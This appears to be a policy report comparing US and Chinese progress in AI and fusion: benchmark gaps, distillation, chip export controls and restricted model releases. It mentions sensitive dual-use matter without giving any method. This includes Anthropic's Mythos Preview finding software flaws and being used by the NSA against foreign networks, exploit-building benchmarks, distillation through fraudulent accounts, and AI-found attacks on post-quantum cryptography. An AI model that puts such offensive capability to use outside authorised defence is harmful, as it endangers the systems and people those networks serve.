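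How far a Chinese model appears to lag depends on which older American model it is compared with. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 on Epoch's scale when it came out on 25 July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.0 in late March, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 146.8 in mid-April. Qwen3 was therefore four months behind counting from Gemini 2.5 Pro, or a little over three counting from o3. The blogger scaling01 describes this bias in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's releases and measure the distance between the lines.

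The measured gap also depends on when models are released. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, slightly below Qwen3's score in July, and by then the American models at that level were about eight months old. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.4 points above DeepSeek-V3.2, which at that rate is also a gap of about eight months.

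In 2026 the lag in points and the lag in months stopped matching as closely. Epoch AI reports that since January the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At the older trend of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the frontier was probably climbing faster and each month of lag covered more progress. The blogger thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that "the months are denser now." He estimated that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot launched in July, was at least four months behind and probably six, fewer than before.

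### What the US government's testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests models for the US government. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

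1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values for each model's ability and each task's difficulty that best fit the whole table of passes and failures, with equal weight on each area. It scales the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 has 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 has about a 7% chance of solving it, according to the fitted model.

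DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 scored 96% or 97% on three sets of contest mathematics, nearly the same as GPT-5.5. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language, and 46% to 79% on a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI wrote PortBench and hasn't published it, and few outsiders have seen the puzzles, so models are unlikely to have trained on either. CAISI also fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, whereas a company can choose which scores to publish.

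CAISI is part of the US government, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it may have a political agenda. DeepSeek's open weights make CAISI's work easier to check, because anyone with enough chips can download the same model and repeat the public tests. CAISI also reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on one science benchmark, to rule out a mistake in how it ran the model.

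In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level overall with GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In hacking the lag was four months. The drop from the earlier eight-month lag may not mean China is catching up, because the July tests left out abstract-reasoning puzzles, on which DeepSeek had done badly. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek V4.

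The public reception of GLM-5.2 was much warmer. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported praise from Silicon Valley for the model's ability to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic tasks. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's private coding test put it well below Opus 4.6, which is older than both. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI official, said that month that the American lead was six to nine months, which fits CAISI's figures better than it fits the praise.

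### Why the estimates disagree

In May, The Decoder contrasted the widening gap CAISI found with the fairly steady one on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The firm has since changed its tests. In version 5 of the index, published on 27 October, 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The tests include coding tasks graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Newly released models may explain some of the increase, but the wider gap supports CAISI's claim that public tests overstate the abilities of Chinese models.

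Old tests also understate gaps because they are too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, among its retired tests. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on it in CAISI's run, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93%. On ExploitBench, which asks models to build working attacks on the engine that runs web code in Chrome, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

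In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. A month later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave 47 for Kimi and 65 for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, so one American release had widened the gap from 12 points to 18. Yet on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, based on the Progress Index, another scale from the same scoring firm. Both findings can be true, because a Chinese model can match a three-month-old American model that was never the very best while the best American model is much further ahead.

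Several of the shortest estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones. That isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States, although Chinese companies now make most of the leading open-weight models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the best open-weight models level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025.

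Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the software nonprofit Mozilla, using a different method, estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. Mozilla used data from METR, a research nonprofit that scores models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured in human working time. It calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If these rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, because a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling and open models gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month. But Mozilla's data stopped on 1 September, before Artificial Analysis changed its tests and Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy.

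The figure of almost no gap comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which found that the difference had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Stanford has previously taken this comparison from Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If it did so again, the percentage is misleading, because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point. They are around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and the American model would win about 56% of votes against the Chinese one. When visitors ask everyday questions, the stronger model also has little chance to show its strength. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's had been lower in March.

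| Measured by | Date | Comparison | American or closed lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | US and Chinese models, many pooled benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| Stanford, in Business Today | March 2026 | Best US and best Chinese model | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, some private tests | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, some private tests | 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
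| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis | October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly private tests | 12 points |

Apart from Stanford's percentage, which measures something else, the estimates agree more closely than the headlines suggest. The best Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind the best American models available to customers, with the gap closer to four months on familiar public tests and closer to eight on unfamiliar ones.

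### Models that nobody outside can test

CAISI's April comparison covers publicly released models. Companies finish a model some time before they sell it, and they can use it inside the company meanwhile, including for AI research. The real gap therefore depends on how long each side holds its models back:

real gap = measured gap + American delay − Chinese delay.

If American companies wait three months to release a model and Chinese companies wait one, a measured gap of six months is really eight. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays well, but a few public facts suggest that the American one is longer. In June, according to Axios, the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of worries about safety and national security. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. But Chinese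 companies hold things back too. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis ranked it.

This hidden gap matters more if AI speeds up AI research, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their own models already do so. A company with a better private model would then be improving faster than its published scores show, and a rival relying on those scores would underestimate its lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, what each side believes about the gap can change how much risk it takes.

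### How much of the gap distillation closes

Distillation, training on a stronger model's outputs, makes the Chinese models look closer to American ones than their developers' independent research alone would. The size of this effect is unclear. Measuring it exactly would require two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with American outputs and one without, and only the Chinese companies could build them.

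American officials think the effect is large. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that American firms also help to supply the data used to train Chinese models. Its report recommends penalties for extraction and support for American open-weight models. The report has a classified annex, so outsiders can't weigh all of its evidence, and its conclusion is more useful as a record of what Congress believes than as a measurement.

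Uneven test results offer some independent evidence of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. A distilled model should do best on the kinds of question its trainers thought to ask, and less well on long or unusual tasks. Kimi K3 fits this pattern. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it still beat GLM-5.2 and suggests distillation as a possible reason for the shortfall. thezvi calls the model "somewhat distilled" and judges it closer to the frontier in post-training, the stage that distillation helps most, than in the earlier training on raw text. But training a model hard on public benchmarks would produce a similar pattern without distillation.

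Hacking may also be a weak area for reasons other than distillation. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking scale, compared with a four-month average for open models on all tests. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which lagged less in hacking than overall. If distillation alone explained the weakness, two models from the same company should not differ so much, although the testers used different benchmarks.

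Ahmed writes that the gap could grow to as much as nine months as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. The gap is now four to eight months, so the forecast implies that the two measures together could add one to five months, a small effect for measures that both governments treat as decisive. Distillation can help a company catch up with a released model sooner, but not with one that an American company keeps for itself, because a company can only copy a model it can query.

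### Chips, people and electricity

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in scores. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, roughly 16 times the 4.2 × 10^24 that Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure as speculative. Extra compute doesn't guarantee a better score. Elon Musk's company xAI used perhaps 120 times as much as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which came out before both models and scored 147.4, lower than GPT-5.

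That ratio could mean that Chinese engineers have become very good at doing more with fewer chips, or that they saved compute through distillation, which is training on the outputs of models that Americans had already paid to develop. The first explanation would mean that chip controls have partly failed, and the second that they will work better once distillation stops. Both are probably true to some extent, and the published numbers don't show how much each contributed.

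Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds China back, and that its supposed advantages matter little for frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity doesn't help without chips to use it. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Qian estimates that Chinese companies pay around an eighth of what American companies do.

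She is arguing against people who use China as a reason not to slow AI development, so she has an interest in playing down China's advantages. But her point about data is well supported. Companies in both countries train on much the same internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. They also use a growing share of their computing power for post-training, which needs specialised data that raw surveillance records can't supply.

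### The lasers and the tokamaks

In fusion, the United States holds the clearest laboratory first of either race. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility produced the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target, 3.15 megajoules from 2.05. Later experiments there released 3.9 megajoules in July 2023, 5.2 in February 2024 and a record 8.6 in April 2025. China's largest working laser of this kind, Shenguang-III, delivers about a tenth as much laser energy as the American one. In January 2025 Reuters reported that satellite images showed a much larger facility under construction in Mianyang, with an experiment hall that one analyst measured at about 50% larger than the American one. The American facility exists mainly for weapons research and the new Chinese one may too, so a government might build it even if it did not expect to sell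 electricity.

The tokamak race is closer. The highest gain in any tokamak is still 0.67, which the Joint European Torus in Britain reached in 1997. Two machines under construction are meant to reach a gain above 1.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to pass a gain of 1 in 2027 with SPARC, the machine it is finishing in Massachusetts. Strong magnets allow SPARC to be small, with a plasma ring 1.85 metres in radius, compared with 6.2 metres for ITER. Google and the Italian energy company Eni have agreed to buy electricity from ARC, the power plant due to follow SPARC in the early 2030s. Eni's agreement is worth more than $1 billion.

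China has two tokamaks in Hefei that newspapers often confuse, partly because they call both an "artificial sun". One of them, EAST, has been running since 2006. On 20 January 2025 its operators held a very hot, well-insulated plasma for 1,066 seconds, more than doubling their previous record of 403 seconds. Three weeks later the French tokamak WEST held a plasma for 1,337 seconds. These are endurance records, and a power plant will need that endurance, but neither machine burns tritium or produces useful amounts of fusion energy. EAST's 1,066 seconds can't be compared directly with the American laser's 8.6 megajoules, because the first measures how long a plasma lasted and the second measures how much fusion energy was released.

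BEST, the new machine, is China's counterpart to SPARC and will burn deuterium and tritium. In October 2025, builders lowered the base of its outer vessel into place. The base weighs more than 400 tonnes. They plan to finish the machine by the end of 2027 and to demonstrate electricity around 2030.

If everyone keeps to these dates, SPARC will pass a gain of 1 at about the time BEST's builders finish assembling it, and BEST will then need more time to reach full performance. But BEST could generate electricity before Commonwealth does, because SPARC has no turbines and Commonwealth must first build a second machine, ARC. China could therefore lose the race to a gain of 1 and still be first to make electricity with a tokamak, although a small demonstration can use far more power than it makes. Helion's plant in Washington State might generate electricity before either, if its disputed physics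 works.

### What each side spends

Four figures come up repeatedly in arguments about fusion money, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $6.5 billion, China, since 2023 | Commission on the Scaling of Fusion Energy, 2025 | The commission's estimate of Chinese investment over nearly three years |
| $2.1 billion, China Fusion Energy Company | The company's registered capital of 15 billion yuan, July 2025 | Money that its shareholders have promised to pay in |
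| $806 million, United States, 2026 | Congress's budget for the Department of Energy's fusion science programme | One year of civilian research, without the National Ignition Facility |
| $10 billion, private, worldwide | International Atomic Energy Agency | All private investment up to 2025 |

The $6.5 billion figure calls for the most caution. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, convened the commission, whose members included the heads of fusion companies. The commission recommended that Congress spend $10 billion on fusion, some of which would go to such companies. The estimate may still be right, but the people who published it stood to gain from a high one.

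In 2024 Jean Paul Allain, who runs the Department of Energy's fusion science office, gave *The Wall Street Journal* a lower estimate of China's spending, about $1.5 billion a year. Over the commission's period of almost three years, that comes to a little over $4 billion. Adding the state company's $2.1 billion brings the total to about $6.2 billion, close to the commission's $6.5 billion. The commission's figure may therefore already include the company's capital, in which case adding the two would count the same money twice.

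The state company's $2.1 billion in capital isn't a yearly budget either, because Chinese law gives shareholders of such a company up to five years to pay in what they have promised. Spread over five years, it is about $420 million a year. China National Nuclear Corporation holds about half of the capital, and a branch of the oil company PetroChina is among the other investors.

China's government outspends the American government on fusion by roughly two to one on Allain's figure and nearly three to one on the commission's. The true ratio is somewhat lower, because the American budget leaves out the weapons programme that pays for the National Ignition Facility. The United States leads in private investment. Commonwealth alone had raised almost $3 billion by the summer of 2025, more than three times the annual American civilian fusion budget. But a dollar goes further in China, where engineers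 earn less. The two countries may therefore be spending comparable amounts in total, with more of the American money coming from private investors. This matters for secrecy because Congress can tell a national laboratory to publish, but has much less control over a company that has paid for its own results.

### Forecasts and their record

Most fusion companies in the survey cited by the Congressional Research Service expect a commercially viable plant by 2035. Fusion researchers have made similar forecasts since at least the 1950s. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that someone would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by the turn of the century. The National Ignition Facility opened in 2009, and its managers aimed to reach ignition by 2012 but did not do so until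 2022. In 2014 the defence company Lockheed Martin said it could have a prototype of a truck-sized reactor in five years, but it never showed a working one.

Companies now building fusion machines have also fallen behind schedule. In 2021 Commonwealth said that SPARC would show net energy by 2025. The date is now 2027, so a four-year plan has become at least a six-year one. Helion forecast that it would produce net electricity in 2024, and it did not. The companies in the survey forecast viable plants about ten years ahead. If they are wrong by the same proportion as Commonwealth, those plants will arrive around 2040.

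Supporters of fusion fairly reply that many of the old forecasts assumed budgets that never came. In 1976 American planners charted how soon a power plant would follow from different levels of spending. On the lowest path the plant never arrived, and later Congresses spent less than that. Supporters argue that private investors and the Chinese state are now supplying the missing money. Strong superconducting tape is also new, and it changes what a small machine can do. But neither the money nor the tape settles questions that no one has tested, such as whether a blanket can breed enough tritium. More spending would speed up those tests without guaranteeing good results.

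Chinese forecasts have a shorter public record than American ones, but that isn't a reason to trust them more. State institutes compete for funds as companies do. If BEST is to produce electricity in 2030, its operators will have only about two years after construction to learn to control a burning plasma, which nobody has yet done in a tokamak.

### Who is first, and in which sense

The United States leads China in AI capability by four to eight months on released models, and probably by more on unreleased ones. It also leads in sales, though less securely. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, closed models took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, but Mozilla counted seven Chinese models among the ten most used in August 2026. The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy,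 and that much of this use is hard to track. One reason for their wide use is price. In CAISI's April tests, DeepSeek V4 cost less than a comparable small American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Cheap, open models can still be hard to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs dozens of specialised chips in Mozilla's suggested setup. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on the index Mozilla used. Most users therefore rent these models from a company that has the chips. The scale of AI still depends on hardware, where China remains well behind.

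The United States leads in laser fusion, but no country yet leads in tokamaks. The American tokamak SPARC is likely to reach a gain of 1 before China's BEST does, but China has a good chance of being the first to generate electricity from a tokamak. No one can say who will build fusion plants in large numbers. China's state spending and its record with solar panels favour it, while most of the private money and customers with signed contracts are American.

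These leads would affect openness more predictably if governments knew how large a lead they needed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows, and so should make that lead as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead was enough, none had a clear answer. A government that doesn't know how large a lead it needs can decide that any lead, whether four months or eight, is too small for it to share anything.

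## What the two sides have shared and withheld in AI

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department began to restrict what China could buy.

### Chips just below the line

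Rules issued by the US Commerce Department on 7 October 2022 required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making advanced ones. The department said it did this because China used such chips for weapons and surveillance. A chip needed a licence only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, therefore sold China the H800, a version of its H100 with the same calculating speed but slower links to other chips. A year later the department dropped the condition about links, so the H800 needed a licence too, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new rules.

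The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing performance on the Commerce Department's measure, but it reads from its memory faster. Processing performance matters most in training. A chip running a finished model spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so the H20 runs finished models well. Reasoning models have made this use much more important.

The US government has changed its policy on selling Nvidia's AI chips to China several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance, with 25% going to the government.

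Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, say that Chinese developers who build on American chips stay dependent on them, while a ban gives Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, a captive market. Opponents answer that China is short of computing power now, and that Beijing will support Huawei whatever Washington sells. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and they later discouraged companies from buying it. Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officials were turning H200s away, though Beijing approved a first batch later that month. These restrictions suggest that Beijing thought American chips would hurt Huawei, as supporters of the sales argue. But Chinese companies kept trying to buy the chips, evidently because they found domestic ones worse, which supports the opponents' case.

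Chinese companies could also get around the rules without importing chips. Export law governed where a chip went, so a Chinese company could remotely use Nvidia chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. In early December, Congress was considering even stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

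### Whether the controls slowed China

Chinese developers have said that a shortage of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 says the model has narrower knowledge of the world than the best closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Chinese factories have not made up the shortage. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions.

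Smuggling is better evidence that the export controls failed than DeepSeek-V3, the usual example. V3 came out in December 2024 and performed close to the leading American models after about two months of training on 2,048 H800s. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, so V3 mostly shows that Washington set its first threshold in the wrong place. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the top of that range, smugglers would have rivalled Huawei as a supplier of AI chips.

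Chinese models trail American ones by about as much as they did in 2023, although the gap in computing power is many times wider than the gap in scores. Sceptics can conclude that the controls deprived China of a great deal of computing power but added very little to America's lead. Supporters can reply that Chinese companies would have caught up without the controls, and that distillation has hidden some of the damage. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but the controls have probably limited the size of Chinese training runs and the number of customers that Chinese companies can serve, and done more to keep the gap from closing than to widen it. They also encouraged Beijing to spend more on its own chips, an effect that will take years to show.

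The November rule is a clearer test. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. If that is right, the effect should show in test scores during 2027.

### Distillation

Customs officers cannot stop distillation, because it requires only an account. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Three US security agencies made a similar accusation on 8 September. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that they accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale"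 distillation of American models.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since American developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice isn't in itself illegal. The American complaint rests on the false accounts and on the companies' terms of service, which restrict customers from using the models' answers to build competitors. Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation matters. One unnamed American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

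Companies can respond to distillation by showing less of what their models produce. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason. This kept the full reasoning from anyone trying to distill the model, but also from paying customers and safety researchers. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with its full reasoning visible, and laboratories everywhere, including American ones, could train on it.

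### Models that only some people can use

In April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to sell it to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a scheme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the founding partners included Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Apple and Cisco. Anthropic later extended the scheme to about 200 organisations, among them NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Within weeks, participants had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model. Allied institutions therefore had access, but so did many more American companies, and a private firm chose who was included.

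In February the Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk" after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Yet Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was using Mythos Preview. According to Gizmodo's *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic*, the NSA was using the model to attack foreign networks, probably Chinese and Iranian. A model that Anthropic had held back for defensive reasons had also become an offensive tool, so Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether the restriction was ever about safety.

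By the middle of the year, the U.S. government was making more of the decisions about access to American AI models. The administration reportedly pressed Anthropic to cut off access to two models, and The Information described a "new normal" after that dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the federal government's request, and that this was the best way to reach a wide release soon.

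In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and the government has since relied largely on requests that companies find hard to refuse. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares this arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The user interstice, who reposted the story on the forum LessWrong, thought its most interesting detail was that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. Outsiders don't know which models these were.

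These restrictions have usually been short. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI prepared a broad release of its Astra model and initially reserved only the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale in November. A delay of a few months gives defenders time to repair software, but Chinese developers can start distilling a model as soon as it is on sale.

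### Why Chinese companies give models away

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have published the weights of models that cost them a great deal to train, partly because they are behind. A foreign company that wouldn't send its data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines, and a developer short of chips can let others serve its model from their data centres. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and a popular free model brings it customers, much as in Bostrom's example of the mining company. Liang said in the 2024 interview that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that DeepSeek's real asset was its team. He also thought that publishing helped to attract talent.

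The Chinese government's global AI plan of July 2025 promotes open-source cooperation, and widely used Chinese models give the country influence over how others build. But companies' choices about which models to publish follow their commercial position quite closely. ByteDance, which owns one of China's most popular chatbots, keeps its best models closed. Alibaba published many versions of Qwen3 but sold its largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 at launch in July 2025 but did not do so for Kimi K3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek, however, published its strongest model, V4 Pro, in April.

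American companies behave similarly. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models that were well below its best. Meta was the leading American publisher of weights while it was trying to catch up, but it kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026. If companies publish weights because they are behind, Chinese companies will publish less as their models improve. Chip controls may have the side effect of prolonging Chinese openness, because they keep Chinese companies behind.

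### Minerals and passports

In August 2023 Beijing began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optical equipment. China produces about 98% of the world's newly refined gallium. On 3 December 2024, one day after Washington restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need, Beijing banned exports of both metals, and of antimony, to the United States. It cited national security, but the timing leaves little doubt that it was retaliating.

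The restrictions had an effect, but some material still got through. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium could cost the American economy $3.4 billion. Reuters later found that large shipments of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico, just as Nvidia chips were reaching China through third countries.

Rare earths, metals that go into powerful magnets, gave Beijing more leverage. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks a magnet shortage forced Ford to stop a factory in Chicago. In October 2025 Beijing announced rules that would have covered foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, with case-by-case review when the buyer made advanced chips. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign goods made with American technology.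 After Trump and President Xi Jinping met on 30 October, Beijing suspended the October rules for a year and Washington paused an expansion of its own blacklist.

Minerals are more useful for bargaining than knowledge is, because a state can stop shipments and later resume them. But each embargo weakens that leverage by giving foreign buyers a reason to open mines and refineries elsewhere. That may be why China has also banned exports of its technology for separating rare earths and making magnets.

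The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential work, or that American authorities might detain them as bargaining chips. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that was founded in China and had moved to Singapore. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that China had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, and Beijing blocked the deal the following month. Letting anyone download DeepSeek's weights while refusing to let an American company buy a Chinese team makes sense if officials share Liang's view that the team is the real asset.

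### Who wanted the withholding

Nvidia's losses are the clearest sign that governments rather than companies drive the chip controls. Nvidia lobbied against the controls and redesigned its products to get round them. Chinese mining companies similarly lost customers because of government rules.

Model access is harder to judge, because the same policy often serves safety, security and profit. An American company that blocks distillation protects both the country's lead and its own revenue. The companies had reasons to object before the security agencies did, and the companies supplied much of the public evidence. A limited release can also help sell a model. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public this autumn, and Axios described them as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that they were safe.

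In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated, although the government had not required it to. Amodei later said that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Some of that money would have come from customers who were also competitors, so the loss was smaller than the figure suggests, but the decision is still hard to explain by profit.

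### What AI found in the internet's locks

In the cryptography affair of late 2026, the companies and the government disagreed about whether to do the research at all. Two computers with no prior contact set up a private connection using a mathematical problem that is easy to create and very hard to solve. In RSA, a widely used system, anyone can multiply two huge prime numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. Elliptic-curve systems use a different problem for the same purpose. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so in 2024 the US standards institute, NIST, published "post-quantum" replacements. Most of these use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where finding the shortest step from one point to another is hard.

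AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptographic systems this year, and Anthropic at first published what it found. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, and on a shortened form of the common cipher AES. The HAWK attack cut the work needed to break the scheme's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and no system in use depended on it.

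Anthropic was slower to publish its next results, on lattices. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that the company shared them privately with several cryptographers in November. Rumours that AI had broken encryption spread before Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. The main result was a quantum attack that, in theory, beats known methods on some of the problems behind two NIST standards, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. A group of more than 20 cryptographers confirmed that the standards were still secure. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi quotes Elliot Glazer, who called the weeks of secrecy shameful and blamed them for needless panic.

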